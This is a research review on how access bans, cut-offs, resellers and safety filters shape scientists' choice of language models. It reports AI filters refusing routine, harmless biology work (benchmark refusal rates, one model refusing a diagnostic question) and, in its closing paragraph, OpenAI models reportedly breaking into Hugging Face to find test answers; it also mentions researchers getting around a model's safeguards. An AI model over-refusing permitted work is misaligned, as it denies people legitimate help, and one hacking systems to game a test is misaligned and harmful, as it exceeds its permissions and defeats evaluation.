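Some Chinese researchers reached US models through resellers, such as the "transfer stations" that sell access to Claude. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied these services, which they call shadow APIs. Among papers accepted at two major AI conferences in 2024, they found 92 projects whose public code called a language model's API, 21 of which used a shadow API. They then traced the same services through other code and identified 17 resellers used in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Most of the authors worked in places where developers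 restrict access, such as China.

These papers are direct evidence that covert access continued after the period Bao and colleagues studied. Price was a motive as well as exclusion, because resellers charged less than the official price.

The resellers did not always provide the model they advertised. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model endpoints from three resellers, and 11 failed a test that identifies a model by its characteristic answers. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent through the official service and about 37 percent through the resellers. A paper from a blocked country that reports Gemini results may therefore have used another model without the researchers knowing, so counts of closed models in such papers may include some that were misidentified.

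### The models that researchers name

Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched the full text of 21.3 million papers for 98 families of language models. Related versions belong to the same family, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 both count as GPT. The search found possible model names in 339,787 papers, but many were false matches. For instance, "solar" usually refers to the sun, not the language model SOLAR.

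Dunivin used three classifiers to narrow the collection. One removed words that did not refer to a model, and another removed models that authors mentioned but did not use, as when they summarised earlier work. The last removed passages resembling disclosure statements, in which authors typically report that ChatGPT corrected their grammar. Dunivin also dropped papers that had no usable date or fell outside the period, which left 157,446 papers that used a model as a research tool or studied one.

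Many of these papers reveal little about which models researchers prefer. A benchmark that ranks twelve models will include Qwen because readers expect it. Dunivin therefore concentrated on papers that used a single model family, about 40 percent of the total. A sociologist who needs one model to sort 50,000 newspaper articles has to choose, and the choice reflects what is available, affordable and good enough.

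In 2023, 80.9 percent of papers that used a single model family used GPT. By the first half of 2026, GPT's share had fallen to 44.2 percent, while open-weight families together reached 44.0 percent. Qwen alone had 22.0 percent, compared with 8.6 percent for Meta's Llama and 3.0 percent for DeepSeek. DeepSeek is much less prominent here than in Microsoft's figures for the general public, which suggests that a popular chatbot is not necessarily popular for research. Llama's share fell after peaking at 12.0 percent in 2025, so scientists were not moving toward every open-weight family.

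Dunivin compared the use of open-weight models according to where a paper's first and last authors worked. Researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of using one that other researchers had, after adjustment for publication date and research field. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 30 percent of other researchers used an open-weight model, for example, this ratio would mean that about 49 percent of researchers at Chinese institutions did. Without the adjustment for field, the ratio was 2.87, so part of that larger difference arises because researchers at Chinese institutions work more in fields where open-weight models are more common.

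The difference comes almost entirely from Chinese models. In 2023, the adjusted share of papers using a Chinese open-weight model family was 2.2 percent among papers from Chinese institutions and 0.3 percent among papers with no observed link to China. By 2026, the shares were 37.1 and 9.2 percent. Papers from Chinese institutions were slightly less likely to use open-weight models from other countries, at 15.0 percent against 18.5 percent.

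### Where the growth came from

Dunivin could establish a country for 48,129 of the single-family papers. Among these, open-weight use rose from 12.8 percent in 2023 to 35.8 percent in 2026, or 23.1 points before rounding. A group of researchers can contribute to such a rise by using open-weight models more often or, if it already uses them heavily, by writing a larger share of the papers. The calculation separates the two:

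contribution = average share of papers × change in use + average use × change in share of papers

Suppose a country's share of papers fell from 32 to 28 percent while its open-weight use rose from 20 to 60 percent. The 40-point rise in use, multiplied by the country's average share of papers (30 percent), adds 12 points to the total. The 4-point fall in its share of papers, multiplied by its average use (40 percent), subtracts 1.6 points. The country's net contribution is 10.4 points.

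The actual figures for Chinese institutions are similar. Greater use added 12.1 points and a smaller share of papers subtracted 1.9, for a contribution of 10.2 of the 23.1 points. That is 44.0 percent of the growth, much larger than these institutions' 24.8 percent share of the 2026 papers in this sample. The open-weight share of all single-family papers in 2026 is also 44.0 percent, by coincidence.

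Their true contribution may be larger still. OpenAlex, the database of author affiliations, is incomplete for recent papers, and Dunivin could find a country for only 39.5 percent of the 2026 papers that used Qwen. If many of the missing papers came from China, the apparent fall in China's share of papers is partly an artefact of these gaps. The gaps also explain why open-weight use is 35.8 percent in this sample but 44.0 percent in the full set.

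The other 12.9 points of growth came from papers with no observed Chinese institution. Authors with Chinese names accounted for 3.7 of these points and everyone else for 9.2. Most of these researchers probably worked in countries where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all permit use. More than half of the growth in open-weight models therefore seems to have come largely from researchers who did not face country restrictions.

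### From covert access to domestic models

Together, the two studies suggest a sequence. In 2023 Chinese scientists wanted ChatGPT, and many got it despite the block. They hardly used Chinese open-weight models for research, although OpenAI had excluded China from the beginning. Their use of these models grew after Alibaba and DeepSeek released much better ones, while the block remained in place. Exclusion alone was evidently not enough to move Chinese scientists to domestic models, though it may have made them readier to switch once good ones appeared.

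The sequence is plausible, but no study has followed the same activity from start to finish. Bao and colleagues measured the use of AI for writing, which Dunivin tried to exclude. A biologist in Wuhan might polish abstracts with a covert ChatGPT account and classify patient records with Qwen, and would appear in both studies without having switched from ChatGPT to Qwen.

Domestic models did not end covert access either. In 2026, 37.1 percent of single-family papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model and 15.0 percent used another open-weight model, which leaves about 48 percent that used a closed one. Not all of these papers involved covert access, because some closed models are Chinese, such as Alibaba's Qwen-Max, and some authors had colleagues abroad who could use ChatGPT legally.

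In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) extracted the models used in 74,029 papers on natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language. They counted a closed model only if it came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so their figures leave out Chinese closed models. From 2023 to 2026, 55.5 percent of China's papers used at least one of these closed models, compared with 56.4 percent of US papers. In this field at least, Chinese researchers report using US closed models almost as often as Americans do, despite a complete ban by all three developers.

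China's papers also used open-weight models more often, at 68.3 percent against 56.5 percent. A paper that compares GPT with Qwen counts as using both closed and open-weight models, so many Chinese language researchers used open models alongside US closed models rather than instead of them.

### Exclusion and home-country preference

China is both a blocked market and the home of Qwen and DeepSeek. Besides their price and fluency in Chinese, these models have other advantages there: domestic cloud companies host them, colleagues know how to use them, and universities can adopt them without breaking anyone's terms. An access barrier and a preference for home-grown models would both lead Chinese institutions to use more Qwen, so either could explain the 27.9-point gap between Chinese institutions and papers with no link to China. Dunivin says the data cannot separate the effect of access from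 the effects of performance, price, language or institutional support.

The best comparison would be a country that makes leading open-weight models and has full access to US services. The United States is an imperfect candidate because its scientists are familiar with both kinds of model. Chinese scientists working abroad are a rougher substitute, since many share the language and professional networks of colleagues in China without facing the block on US services. Among papers whose first or last author had a Chinese name but no observed Chinese institution, 15.4 percent used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2 percent of papers with no link to China.

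The extra 6.2 points suggest that language or professional ties have some influence even without an access barrier. The estimate could be too high or too low. A name doesn't show where someone grew up or which languages they speak. Affiliation records are incomplete, so some of these authors may work in China, and the group may include researchers in Hong Kong, where the US developers also refuse service.

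Scientists who lost access to ChatGPT because of the block could have switched to Llama as well as to Qwen, since Llama's weights were available for download throughout these years. In 2026, however, researchers at Chinese institutions used non-Chinese open-weight models slightly less than other researchers did. This is only weak evidence of a preference for home-country models, because a scientist looking for a substitute in 2026 would pick the best free model, which by then was often Qwen.

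Scientists also have reasons unrelated to nationality for choosing open weights. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined foundation models of every type, including image models, and found that 78 percent of the models adopted in science since 2019 were open. Researchers customised open models in 40 percent of cases and closed ones in 18 percent. A group that wants to retrain a model on its own microscope images needs the weights, regardless of the country it works in.

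Developers also shut down closed models. Dong and colleagues report that, by June 2026, 34.3 percent of the papers that used a closed model from the three US developers relied on at least one that had since been shut down. Nobody can rerun those experiments through an official service. A scientist who can't rerun a study for this reason may download Qwen for the next one, and that choice would look the same in the data as a response to exclusion.

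### Russia, Iran and Hong Kong

Blocked places that do not produce the leading open-weight models can help separate the two explanations. The best available figures are the country rates that Dong and colleagues report for language research from 2023 to 2026. They split credit for each paper among the countries where its authors work.

| Place | US developers' services | Papers | Used a US closed model | Used an open-weight model |
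|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Excluded | 8,306 | 55.5% | 68.3% |
| Hong Kong | Excluded | 621 | 61.1% | 74.3% |
| Russia | Excluded | 189 | 36.7% | 58.9% |
| Iran | Excluded | 138 | 43.4% | 44.7% |
| United States | Permitted | 7,374 | 56.4% | 56.5% |
| Singapore | Permitted | 660 | 64.2% | 69.6% |
| Taiwan | Permitted | 323 | 44.5% | 40.6% |
| Poland | Permitted | 163 | 33.6% | 38.1% |
| Saudi Arabia | Permitted | 123 | 51.2% | 44.6% |

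Hong Kong and Singapore are the most natural comparison. Both are rich cities with strong universities that teach in English and many Chinese-speaking researchers, but the three US developers serve Singapore and not Hong Kong. Use of US closed models is three percentage points lower in Hong Kong than in Singapore, and use of open-weight models is five points higher. We would expect both differences if the block pushed researchers toward open-weight models, but with about 650 papers from each city, they could be due to chance. Any effect of the block on language researchers in Hong Kong has probably been small.

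Russia is the strongest sign that exclusion matters. Open-weight use there exceeds closed-model use by 22 points, the widest gap among the 37 countries and regions with the most papers. Open-weight use is also about 21 points higher in Russia than in Poland, and sampling error is unlikely to account for all of that difference. Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek had a larger share in Russia than in Iran, which fits the pattern.

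However, Russian researchers used US closed models at least as much as Polish researchers did, so they seem to have added open models without dropping closed ones. Those open models may not be Chinese. Dong and colleagues do not break down open models by origin within each country. Across all the papers they studied, Llama and Meta's other open models appeared in 15,126 papers, compared with 8,788 for Qwen and 3,815 for DeepSeek.

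Iran shows no such excess. Its use of open-weight models matches Saudi Arabia's, and it uses US closed models less than Saudi Arabia does but more than Poland does.

Co-authors abroad may explain some of this. If two researchers in Tehran write a paper with two in Toronto, Iran receives credit for half a paper. If the Toronto authors run GPT-4, that half still counts as Iranian use of a closed model. This affects every country in the table but matters most where researchers have no legal access of their own.

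### Cuba, Africa and the cost of running a model

There appears to be no study like Dunivin's for Cuba or any African country, and none for Russia or Iran that separates Chinese open-weight models from others. Dong and colleagues calculated rates for 74 countries and regions, but Cuba and the African countries are all outside the 37 with the most papers, so any figure for one of them would rest on fewer than 120 papers from a single field. Small samples also limit studies of writing style. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) gives no estimates for Africa or South America because too few papers came from either.

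This gap is serious because scientists in poor countries may respond to barriers differently from those in China. Dong and colleagues found that richer countries tended to use open-weight models more. In each year from 2023 to 2025, countries with an open-weight share 10 percentage points higher had, on average, a GDP per head 20 to 33 percent higher. The cost of chips to run the larger models may explain this.

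In 2025, researchers in poorer countries relied more on older language models such as BERT, which dates from 2018 and runs on modest hardware. From 2023 to 2026, 71.9 percent of Iran's papers used a model of that generation, compared with 55.6 percent in the United States. In Bangladesh, where the US developers allow people to use their models, 80.3 percent did. Poverty can therefore keep researchers on old models even without an access barrier, and an excluded researcher with little money may stay with BERT and never adopt Qwen.

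### What publications leave out

Papers record only a small part of scientists' AI use. Trišović and colleagues estimate that about 1.5 percent of publications in 2024 used or customised a foundation model as part of the research. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* reports that by the end of 2025, nine in ten biomedical papers showed signs of AI-assisted writing or editing. Methods sections don't name the model for most everyday uses, such as fixing code or finding literature, so scientists who moved from ChatGPT to DeepSeek for those tasks would not appear in Dunivin's counts.

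Biology papers are also scarce. Of the single-family papers whose topic Dunivin could identify, 55.9 percent were in computer science, 2.3 percent were in biochemistry, genetics and molecular biology combined, and 0.1 percent were in immunology and microbiology. We can therefore learn almost nothing from bibliometric evidence about whether safety classifiers or trusted-access rules push biologists toward unrestricted models, and country of affiliation would be the wrong measure for those barriers anyway.

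The collections cover some scientists better than others. Trišović and colleagues warn that Semantic Scholar, the database they used, covers mainly English-language publications and that they could analyse only open-access text. The papers Dunivin analysed come from a full-text collection by the organisation that runs Semantic Scholar and probably have the same skew. Chinese and Russian scientists who publish only in their own languages would be underrepresented, and they may depend more on domestic models. Publication also takes months, so papers from early 2026 often reflect choices researchers made in 2025.

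Better reporting would help distinguish covert access from legal access. Dong and colleagues found that only 14 percent of mentions of closed models included the exact version, and that no major conference or journal checklist had a question about how authors accessed the model. They propose that authors state the provider, access route and region. An author in Beijing who used ChatGPT would then have to either disclose a breach of OpenAI's terms or leave the answer blank.

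## What happened when access was cut off suddenly

Market data and papers compare researchers who differ in many ways besides access. A sudden cut-off allows a better comparison because the same people lose a model overnight, while their language and budget stay the same. Social scientists call this a natural experiment, meaning an event that changes one condition without being planned as research. If people who lost access start using Qwen or DeepSeek in the following weeks, and similar people who kept it do not, the barrier probably caused the change.

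Three cut-offs could help test whether losing access pushes users toward Chinese models. OpenAI blocked API traffic from unsupported countries in July 2024. Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies worldwide in September 2025. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 from all users. Public before-and-after figures seem to exist only for the third, and they show less switching to Chinese models than the headlines suggested.

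### OpenAI's block in July 2024

OpenAI already banned use from China, but developers there could still reach its API and build its models into their own products. CoinGeek, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI would cut off this access on 9 July 2024. A company spokesperson described "additional steps to block API traffic" from regions it did not support. OpenAI has not relaxed the ban since.

Chinese companies competed for the customers OpenAI was about to lose. Alibaba Cloud offered free tokens and help with moving to its Qwen-plus model. Baidu offered extra tokens for its Ernie model, and Zhipu AI, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models, announced a "Special Migration Program". These offers weaken the natural experiment, because the price of the alternatives fell just as access to OpenAI ended. A developer who moved to Qwen that July could have been responding to the block, the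 free tokens or both. The companies were also promoting services they hosted themselves, so a customer who accepted an offer may not have downloaded an open-weight model.

None of the companies appears to have published how many customers moved. Papers can't show this either, because Dunivin's figures are annual and can't separate the effect of the block from that of DeepSeek's popular new model, which arrived only six months later. Some researchers also got around the block by using the resellers that Zhang and colleagues traced.

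### Anthropic's ownership rule in 2025

Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies remains in force. In principle it is the best of the three experiments, because it cut off some companies but not others in the same place. A Chinese-owned drug company in Singapore lost access to Claude while a locally owned one in the same business park kept it, and both faced the same prices, internet connections and choice of other models.

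A researcher could compare what the two companies used before and after September 2025, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison, or even a count of the accounts that Anthropic closed. The comparison would also measure only the effect of losing Claude, because OpenAI and Google both serve Singapore. The Chinese-owned company might have moved to ChatGPT or Gemini instead of Qwen.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

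Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer.

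The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time. The programmer Simon Willison had set a script to call Fable 5 about once a minute and recorded the first failure at 9:59 pm (Willison, 2026). The error message recommended Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. All of Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day. Cloud platforms such as Amazon's were to follow. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the controls followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around the model's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities.

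Fable 5 returned with a new safety classifier that blocked harmless coding requests more often and passed them to Opus 4.8. After 7 July, many subscribers would also have to pay for Fable 5 with usage credits. Someone who stayed away in July might have been avoiding the new classifier or the cost.

A more basic problem with using the episode as evidence about excluded researchers is that it did not affect them. Scientists in Tehran and Beijing lost nothing on 12 June because Anthropic had never served them. Scientists in Paris, Seoul and the United States lost Fable, which they had been able to use for three days. Biologists probably missed it less than programmers, because its filters block professional biology queries. Everyone affected could still use Opus 4.8, ChatGPT or Gemini, which most excluded researchers cannot legally use.

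### GLM-5.2 arrives at the same moment

*Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) reports that Zhipu launched its new flagship model, GLM-5.2, one day after the cut-off. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, called the US restrictions "deeply regrettable" and stressed that the new model was fully open. The company's shares rose by more than 30 percent the following Monday. The company posted that frontier intelligence "should not belong to only a few people", according to *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026).

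Zhipu was probably already launching GLM-5.2 when access was cut off, though the timing helped its publicity. 新智元's *Fable 5突遭下架，GLM-5.2全量开放* (2026), a Chinese report from 14 June, says some subscribers had begun testing the model about two days earlier. Zhipu opened it to all subscribers of its coding service that weekend and published the weights the following week.

GLM-5.2 was also much better than its open-weight rivals. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that it scored 51 on an index of nine evaluations run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the next-best open models scored 44. Opus 4.8 scored 56. A model that good and that cheap would have gained users anyway, so a rise in its traffic after 12 June is not by itself evidence of diversion.

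### What the traffic figures show

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an unsigned blog post, tracks traffic through June on the OpenRouter marketplace. It concludes that Anthropic lost share and that GLM took most of it. The table gives its figures for three weeks. The last two rows give the total for each group of companies.

| Company | 2–8 June, before Fable 5 | 9–15 June, release and withdrawal | 23–29 June, Fable 5 unavailable |
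|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| Zhipu (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.3% |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 10.6% |
| Three US companies | 33.0% | 32.3% | 29.4% |
| Five Chinese companies | 66.8% | 67.6% | 65.8% |

The blog measures Anthropic's loss of share from the week of Fable 5's release, when curiosity about the new model had raised Anthropic's traffic. Compared with the week before the release, Anthropic's share fell by only 1.5 percentage points. OpenRouter's total traffic grew from about 24 to 32 trillion tokens over the same period, so Anthropic's traffic rose from roughly 4.6 to 5.6 trillion. Many customers evidently kept using its other models.

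DeepSeek lost 6.8 percentage points of market share, far more than Anthropic, so GLM probably took much of its new traffic from other Chinese models. The five Chinese companies together had about two-thirds of the market before and after the cut-off. In the last week, about 5 percent of traffic went to companies the blog does not list. Even if all of them were Chinese, the total Chinese share would have risen by less than four points.

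GLM's starting figure of zero is also wrong. In the blog's daily data, the older GLM-5.1 handled about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, nearly 2 percent of the traffic. The weekly shares seem to count only GLM-5.2. With both versions included, GLM rose from about 2 percent to about 7 percent.

Daily figures for 13 to 15 June allow a sharper test, because Fable 5 was gone and GLM-5.2 had not yet reached OpenRouter, but GLM-5.1 was available. GLM-5.1's traffic fell to an average of 43 billion tokens a day, although it might have risen if losing Fable 5 had sent developers looking for a Chinese substitute. Two of those days were a weekend, but traffic was still only 50 billion tokens on the Monday. GLM's traffic jumped to 262 billion on 16 June, the day OpenRouter users first got GLM-5.2, and reached 600 billion on 17 June.

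Strangely, most of the first day's jump went to the old model. The blog suggests that software may have redirected requests automatically or that developers were trying both versions, but it has no records to show which. Either way, the surge followed the new model's arrival rather than Fable 5's disappearance. Three days is a short test because a company may need weeks to change models. Developers who subscribed directly to Zhipu's coding service that weekend also would not appear in OpenRouter's data.

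Chinese models were also gaining long before June. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates that Chinese laboratories' share of OpenRouter's use grew from about 2 percent in mid-2025 to more than 50 percent a year later. In a simple comparison of May with July, growth that was already happening would look like an effect of the cut-off. New releases can also change market share without any change in access. *Quantitative Analysis* cites RAND figures, reported by Reuters, in which Chinese models' global share rose from 3 to 13 percent within two months of DeepSeek R1's release.

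### What people outside the United States said they would do

European officials objected to the order but did not announce a move to Chinese models. The European Commission said on 14 June that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). The next day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the episode underlined the need for such sovereignty. She called for quick measures to reduce dependence on foreign technology, a category that also includes Chinese models.

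Gordon found similar reactions in Asia. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI to strengthen its cyber defences, although that company was also subject to the US government. In South Korea, Sung Kim, founder of the AI company Upstage, called for the country to become as self-reliant as possible. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expected governments and companies to explore models from Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada as well as Chinese ones. A user who leaves a US model because of a cut-off can therefore end up with another US model, a European one or a domestic one.

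Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among cybersecurity and technology customers. Scientific American warned that withdrawals like this could push organisations outside the United States toward weaker tools, Chinese systems or workarounds that are harder to monitor. The OpenRouter figures so far offer little support for the predicted move to Chinese systems. *Quantitative Analysis* quotes the analyst Poe Zhao, who expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement", meaning that developers would send some tasks to GLM-5.2 and keep their other models.

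The coverage barely mentions universities or biotech companies. The best-known account from biotech is second-hand. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which benefits when companies choose open models, described one founder's plan to move 90 percent of a company's AI stack to such models. This single anecdote doesn't establish that the company carried out the plan, or that the open models would be Chinese. Still, the founder's reasoning could be common among small firms that have built their research around one supplier.

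### What a sound study would need

A good before-and-after study needs a comparison group that kept its access. The usual calculation, which economists call difference-in-differences, is:

effect of the cut-off = change among those who lost access − change among similar people who kept it

Suppose the share of researchers using a Chinese model rises from 20 to 32 percent in the group that lost access, and from 20 to 27 percent in the group that kept it. The second group's 7-point rise reflects better models, lower prices and whatever else affected everyone. Subtracting it from the first group's 12-point rise leaves 5 points of diversion. This calculation works only if the two groups would have changed at the same rate without the cutoff, so the study also needs several months of earlier data to check that they had been doing so.

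The June 2026 withdrawal has no natural comparison group, because Anthropic cut off everyone. Comparing customers who had used Fable 5 heavily with those who had stayed on Opus could overstate the withdrawal's effect, because people who try a new Anthropic model on its first day would probably also try GLM-5.2 sooner than others, even without the withdrawal.

The study should follow the same people across all their tools. Anthropic can see that an account has become less active, but not whether its owner switched to Qwen or ChatGPT or stopped using AI. OpenRouter can see when a customer switches between the models it sells, but not when a laboratory downloads a model to its own server. A university that routes its staff's AI requests through a single gateway would have better records, including which department sent each request, but it would still need a survey to find covert accounts and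 local copies of models.

The 2024 cut-off coincided with an offer of free tokens, and the 2026 cut-off with a major model release. A study of either would have to account for this, perhaps by looking at users for whom the offer or the new model was irrelevant. It should also follow researchers after access returns, because if most of those who switched come back within a month, the cut-off interrupted their work but did not change their choice of model.

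### Fear of the next cut-off

A cut-off can influence which model researchers choose, even if they have never lost access to one. A laboratory planning a three-year project has to consider whether its model will still be available in the third year. This access risk depends on how likely a withdrawal is and how much it would disrupt the work. If replacing a model would mean repeating six months of measurements, even a small chance of losing it could justify starting with a slightly weaker model that nobody can withdraw.

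The events of June gave foreign researchers several reasons to worry. Triolo told Gordon that it was the first time a government had ordered a developer to restrict a model by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, a laboratory in Boston might have had to lock out its foreign postdocs but not their American colleagues. According to *Quantitative Analysis*, the US government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Switching to another US developer therefore offered limited protection. Developers' own decisions added to the uncertainty. *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that limits Anthropic had designed to keep out Chinese AI laboratories caused the fiercest backlash among Western researchers, and that the company had already made some concessions by 12 June.

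A downloaded copy of Qwen or one of Mistral's open models removes the risk of a sudden cut-off, but DeepSeek's hosted chatbot does not. Researchers can also keep Claude for daily work and store an open-weight model as a backup. Their traffic would not show this response to access risk until the next cut-off.

The June order offers one way to measure this motive. Americans and foreigners lost Fable 5 on the same evening and got it back on the same day, but only the foreigners learned that they could lose it again because of their nationality. If fear of another cut-off matters, foreigners should have moved further toward open-weight models than comparable Americans, and the difference should have lasted after 1 July. OpenRouter could check this using its customers' accounts, if it can tell where the customers are.

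## What researchers say, and what small tests show

Usage records show which models people chose but rarely why. A few researchers have explained their choices in forum posts and interviews, or run small tests. They cite location, affiliation, safety filters and price as barriers, often more than one at once.

### Complaints on OpenAI's forum

In August 2026 a researcher with a deadline left Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, working on a biology task overnight. Codex stopped and displayed a notice that eligible researchers could apply for trusted access. The researcher complained on OpenAI's community forum in a post titled *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, and several other scientists replied. The researcher warned that favouring selected institutions would hurt scientists in Brazil and other countries where equipment and software are already scarce, but gave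 no example of a Brazilian scientist who had left OpenAI. The researcher was considering cancelling a three-year-old subscription but did not name a replacement.

A virologist in Taiwan reports that OpenAI's filter blocked a question about whether the acidity inside a cell changes while an enterovirus replicates. The virologist pays for a personal account because the university has no budget for one, and the university has no institutional account through which to apply for trusted access. The virologist writes that the policy "forces me to switch to other AI services", but doesn't name them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all permit use from Taiwan, so the other services could be Claude or Gemini rather than DeepSeek.

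Other posters wrote about US services. A diabetes researcher planned to go back to Claude because they were tired of delays and refusals from OpenAI's Astra model. An immunology PhD student in the United States could not use ChatGPT for about half of their work, and asked why OpenAI would not verify individuals. The student's lab was already using Claude and Gemini as well. Another researcher, who had no institution to apply through, could not even get a finished manuscript proofread.

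Nobody in the thread mentions DeepSeek, Qwen or any other Chinese model. The posters are anonymous, and people who threaten to cancel a subscription do not always do it. Still, the thread shows that OpenAI's rules can shut out people who work at universities, including American ones, and that these people may look first to another US company.

### One question about a soap-like chemical

In *Asking open models about molecular biology*, Constantinides and Quick (2026) tested what happens when a biologist turns to open models. Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist at the University of Birmingham, wrote one question about clinical metagenomics, in which laboratories sequence all the DNA in a patient's sample to identify what is infecting them. Most of that DNA is usually human, but laboratories can remove much of it with saponin, a soap-like plant compound that breaks open human cells, and DNase,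 an enzyme that destroys the DNA that spills out. Quick asked how saponin acts on the cells and why the method works best in a salty solution.

The two researchers compared two Claude models with four leading open-weight models, all of them Chinese. Each model could search for and read papers before writing a report, which Quick then graded. The researchers chose the question because little has been published on the mechanism and the answer is counterintuitive.

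| Model | Effort setting | Grade | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Maximum | 85% | $0.99 | 27 min |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Maximum | 85% | $0.05 | 3 min |
| Claude Opus 5 | High | 75% | $2.15 | 7 min |
| Kimi K3 | High | 75% | $0.61 | 19 min |
| GLM-5.3 | Maximum | 75% | $0.36 | 5 min |
| GLM-5.3 | High | 70% | $0.30 | 9 min |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | High | 70% | $0.07 | 14 min |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High | 60% | $0.04 | 4 min |
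| Claude Opus 5.5 | High | Refused | $0.02 | – |

Opus 5.5, the newest Claude model in the test, refused on biosecurity grounds. Two Chinese models beat Opus 5, but only at their maximum setting, and Constantinides and Quick did not run Opus 5 above "high". At "high", Opus 5 tied with Kimi K3 and beat the other three open models. DeepSeek gained 25 points between its two runs for one extra cent, which could reflect the setting or chance in a single run. It is also unclear from the post whether Quick knew which model had written each report.

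Opus 5.5 blocked a harmless question about a diagnostic method, and a biologist could get a good answer from DeepSeek for five cents. This test of a single question shows that such refusals happen, but not how often. One refusal in one attempt is statistically compatible with any refusal rate from about 2.5 percent to 100 percent, and Constantinides and Quick themselves call the test a "single example."

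The slightly older Opus 5 answered the question, so the refusal did not leave open-weight models as the only choice. The post recommends a backup model for tasks that Claude refuses, which is a smaller change than leaving Claude. A biologist who made DeepSeek the default after reading the post might be responding to price, because Opus 5's answer cost 43 times as much.

### How often filters stop ordinary biology

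Larger tests give very different results. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports a test of 52 models that included 144 harmless biology questions, some close to dangerous topics. Almost every model answered nearly all of these questions, and the strictest answered 75 percent. SecureBio calls the refusal of legitimate science a "minority failure mode".

Latch.bio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports much more obstruction. Its benchmark has AI agents attempt 61 routine analyses adapted from published papers. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 percent across 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it use tools, and Anthropic's Opus models had the highest rates. Most refusals came from a filter that blocked the request before the model could process it. For example, GPT-5.5's filter stopped 40 percent of the routine tasks,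 while the model itself declined only 4 percent.

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. The harmless questions that cautious models refused in SecureBio's test were mostly close to dangerous subjects. Latch.bio's analyses came from fields such as virology and immunology and used many terms, like "pathogen", that can trigger a filter. With the same account, a virologist may meet refusals every week and an ecologist only rarely. The Taiwanese virologist's trouble is therefore believable but not representative of biology as a whole.

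Accounts from people close to the field are consistent with this. Latch.bio quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, a partner in its project, who wrote that when using leading models for bioengineering, "my daily experience is one of frustration". *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US security nonprofit, reports that its interviews suggest safeguards often restrict well-meant work. Neither source reports what the frustrated researchers used instead.

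A biologist can get fewer refusals without switching to a Chinese model. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on protein-design tasks in May 2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 47 harmless tasks, which involved human proteins with no link to a pathogen or toxin. On these tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 57.9 percent, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 3.8 percent and xAI's Grok 4.20 3.0 percent. DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, refused none. Kimi K2.6, also Chinese, refused most often, at 91.5 percent, though its successor, Kimi K3, answered Quick's question.

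Weidener and colleagues found no significant difference between US and Asian models in how often they refused harmless tasks. The comparison covered only ten US models and six Asian ones, so it could easily have missed a real difference. For an individual researcher, which company made the model matters more than which country it comes from.

These figures also suggest that the diabetes researcher took a risk by returning to Claude. Opus 4.7 refused more harmless tasks than GPT-5.5, while three other Claude models refused fewer, at about 33 percent. Newer models have since replaced all of these. The Taiwanese virologist would also face a filter in Fable 5, which Anthropic says passes virology requests to Opus 5.

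### Hugging Face and the security researchers

The best-documented switch to a Chinese model comes from cybersecurity, where filters face a similar problem because attackers and defenders can make the same request. Hugging Face switched in July 2026, after the break-in that Hall describes. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the intruders were OpenAI's models, which were looking for the answers to a test they were taking.

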